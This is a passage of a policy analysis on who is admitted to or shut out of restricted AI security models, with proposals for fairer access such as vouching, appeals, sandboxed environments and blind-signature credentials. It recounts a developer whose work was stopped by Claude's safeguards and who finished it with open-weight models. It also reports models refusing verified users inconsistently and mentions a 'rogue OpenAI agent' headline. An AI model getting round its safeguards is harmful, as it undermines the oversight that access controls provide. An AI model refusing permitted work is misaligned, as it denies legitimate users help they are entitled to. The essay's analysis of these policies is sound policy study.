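Redirection can be good for security and still reduce a researcher's income. Mosk didn't measure bounty income, which depends on what the other vendors pay. Suppose a researcher sells eight flaws a year to Glasswing firms at $5,000 each and two to smaller companies at $1,000 each, and earns $42,000. After changes of the size Mosk estimates, the researcher would sell about 3.5 flaws to Glasswing firms and 4.9 to smaller companies, and earn about $22,000, or about half as much. If the smaller companies also paid $5,000, income would fall only from $50,000 to about $42,000.

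Prices are changing as well. Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the changing institutional economics of bugs* (2026) calls cheap discovery a supply shock to programs that pay for each flaw. It notes that the run in which Mythos Preview found one critical flaw cost under $50, although that leaves out the runs that found nothing. Some programs have become harder to use:

- Apple limited the number of open reports after unvalidated AI findings filled its review queue, according to Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*.
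- GitHub split its program into a public and a private scheme, as Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, describes.
- Google froze its open-source program, the subject of Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*.

OpenAI, by contrast, raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). Rare finds may therefore keep their value while common ones lose it.

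Anthropic's access rules probably didn't cause the flood of poor reports, since anyone can produce them with a public model. But filters can make the problem worse. If a model finds a suspected flaw and then refuses to help confirm it, the researcher has to drop the finding, confirm it some other way or send in an unvalidated report.

### Who the rules leave out

Since October, individuals have been able to use Mythos through Anthropic's Defense Access, so the complete exclusion that Mosk studied has ended for many of them. They still can't get Anthropic's offensive tier, and they can get OpenAI's only in rare cases. Those on Anthropic's Pro plan also need separate usage credits to run Mythos.

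Some people who could apply for verified access choose not to. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to a project. Claude found a flaw that took one line to fix, but its safeguards then stopped the work. The engineer objected to the ID check, wait, data retention and risk of rejection that came with applying, and instead used open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 to confirm the problem, help fix it and check the repair. Anthropic might well have approved an application, but the engineer didn't submit one, so a count of rejected applicants would not include this case.

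Researchers who need anonymity can use a pseudonym in public and give the developer their real name, but then they have to trust the developer and its identity checker not to leak the name or hand it to a government. That risk may be too great for someone who reports flaws in their own government's software.

Students, volunteers and new firms have different problems. OpenAI turns away anyone under 18, although official advice on bounty programs recommends against age limits. A university can apply to Anthropic as an organization, but this helps students only if their university does so. Lettertray's volunteer maintainers may have no legal organization, in which case each must apply separately. A new testing firm may need a recent client to qualify for offensive access, while competing for that client with firms that already have such access.

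Approval doesn't guarantee help. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports complaints that models fully answer a verified user's request one day and refuse the same request another day. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense says his firm looks for flaws and writes exploits on local systems to keep control of the material. Chris Thompson of RemoteThreat thinks the restrictions push law-abiding specialists toward Chinese open models. Both companies have specialist staff, so a lone researcher may find it harder to switch to local systems or open models.

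No published survey appears to cover the researchers whom these programs reject or deter. The individual accounts show what kinds of problems exist, but not how common they are.

#### Excluded countries

Anthropic excludes Russia as well as China. This also affects people in other countries, because they use Russian and Chinese products. In Mosk's data, the exploited flaws in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras, which attackers infect and combine into large networks. Attackers can use such a network against a European hospital even if it owns no Chinese equipment.

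Outside researchers found about three-quarters of the flaws in Chinese products disclosed in the six months before and after the launch, and their monthly total rose from 113 to 142. Giving independent researchers better tools could therefore partly make up for excluding Chinese vendors. Russian companies publish so few CVEs that there is little to measure. Nine of them added only ten flaws to Mosk's main comparison.

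### What developers offer

Anthropic says it is working to make Mythos-level capabilities generally available but needs highly robust safeguards first. Individuals can't apply for offensive access, and Anthropic's program rules give no reason. One plausible reason is that the required controls include background checks and company-managed devices, which a person working alone can't credibly vouch for.

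The two-day target for Defense Access reviews and the alternative evidence for small testing firms both make admission easier. OpenAI also plans to reduce refusals on its Astra models for Daybreak Blue. That would help individuals more than faster reviews would, because refusals are currently reduced only on weaker models.

Money has gone mainly to organizations. Besides usage credits for Glasswing members, Anthropic promised $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. The donations may help volunteer maintainers more than credits would, because donated money can pay people to check and repair flaws.

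*Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, from The Next Web, reports that Anthropic also now lets Glasswing members tell outside security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press about their findings under responsible-disclosure norms. According to Quartz (2026), the change came under pressure from lawmakers and others who argued that the earlier limits could disadvantage smaller organizations. The change helps a small company that uses the same component as a Glasswing member, but not a company whose own code no member has searched.

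Wybitul recognized in 2025 that professional certificates aren't available everywhere, and proposed working with regional authorities and approving people manually in the meantime. That could help a capable researcher in a country without a suitable certificate, but not someone in a country the developer refuses to serve.

### Proposals for fairer admission

Admitting more defenders may also let in more attackers. In the first example of the break-even calculation, raising the share of defenders admitted by 10 percentage points adds 10 units of benefit. This is worthwhile if the share of attackers' use that gets through rises by less than five percentage points.

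#### Vouching

Bug bounty platforms know which researchers have submitted valid reports and followed the rules, so they could vouch for people who have no employer or certificate. Anthropic already tells applicants to make any bounty profiles they cite public, which suggests that it considers those profiles. An AI developer could go further and let an individual use its model for some exploit work on a platform's recommendation. The platform would lose the right to make recommendations if too many of the people it recommended misused their access.

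The requirements would need to be modest. Researchers in Mosk's data found something in only about 6% of months on average, so requiring a very recent find would exclude many capable people. It would also exclude newcomers, who account for much of the growth in outside reports. Universities could vouch for newcomers among their students, though a recommendation can't establish intent.

#### Independent appeals

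Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply, but its rules mention no outside review. An independent reviewer could see the full file and correct mistakes without telling the applicant which check failed, information an attacker could use. The share of decisions reversed would also give the public some idea of how often developers reject honest people. Appeals would be too slow for someone in the middle of an incident, and they wouldn't help people whom the published rules exclude.

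#### Supervised research environments

A developer could let less trusted researchers work on machines it controls. In the Lettertray case, the researcher would choose the program, and the model would build an exploit and run it against a test server on those machines. The researcher would learn whether the attack worked, but the exploit would never leave the developer's machines. The system could send the full evidence straight to Lettertray's maintainers.

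This would suit open-source programs that run on an ordinary server, but it would work poorly for medical devices or for a client's network that nobody can copy. A dishonest researcher could also use the flaw's location to write the exploit elsewhere, so it is important that the design sends the report to the maintainers immediately.

#### Private credentials

A researcher could prove that a trusted organization had checked them without revealing their name to the AI developer. Blind signatures, a technique from the 1980s, show how. Suppose a bounty platform publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. The process has four steps:

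1. The researcher picks a pseudonym, 5, and a random number, 2, and computes 5 × 2³ = 40. Dividing 40 by 33 leaves a remainder of 7, which the researcher sends to the platform.
2. The platform checks the researcher's identity and record, then signs by raising what it received to its secret power. Dividing 7⁷ by 33 leaves 28.
3. The researcher divides 28 by the random number, 2, and gets 14. This is the platform's signature on the pseudonym, although the platform never saw the pseudonym.
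4. The AI developer checks the signature with the published numbers. Dividing 14³ by 33 leaves 5, so the signature is genuine.

If the platform signs only one pseudonym per person, a developer that bans the pseudonym also bans the person. But the platform then can't replace a researcher's lost credential without the risk that banned users will get new ones too. Investigators would also have no name to request after an attack, so this approach suits low-risk work better than exploit writing. The researcher's payment details and prompts could still reveal who they are.

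### Exclusion compared with removal

Removing security knowledge from a model denies everyone the same help, but some can do without it more easily than others. Microsoft can pay a large team to search its code without a model, while Lettertray's volunteers can't. Removal would still prevent the model's developer from widening that gap by giving Microsoft a powerful tool that the volunteers lack.

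Those outside a verified access program can be better or worse off than if security knowledge were removed from the model. A hospital that uses Windows benefits when Microsoft finds and repairs more flaws, even if the hospital never applies for access. A bounty researcher who specializes in Windows may lose income for the same reason. A Chinese router maker gets no help from the restricted model under either policy, but under verified access it falls further behind competitors that have access.

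Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue wants to give all defenders powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones", according to Aaj News' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. His company hosts such models. This would help the anonymous researcher and the router maker, but attackers would get the same models without any check.

A developer can also make exclusion less harmful by choosing carefully which tasks require approval. Under Anthropic's rules for Opus 5, for example, an independent researcher could find the missing length check in Lettertray without showing ID, and would need approval only to prove how much damage the flaw could do.
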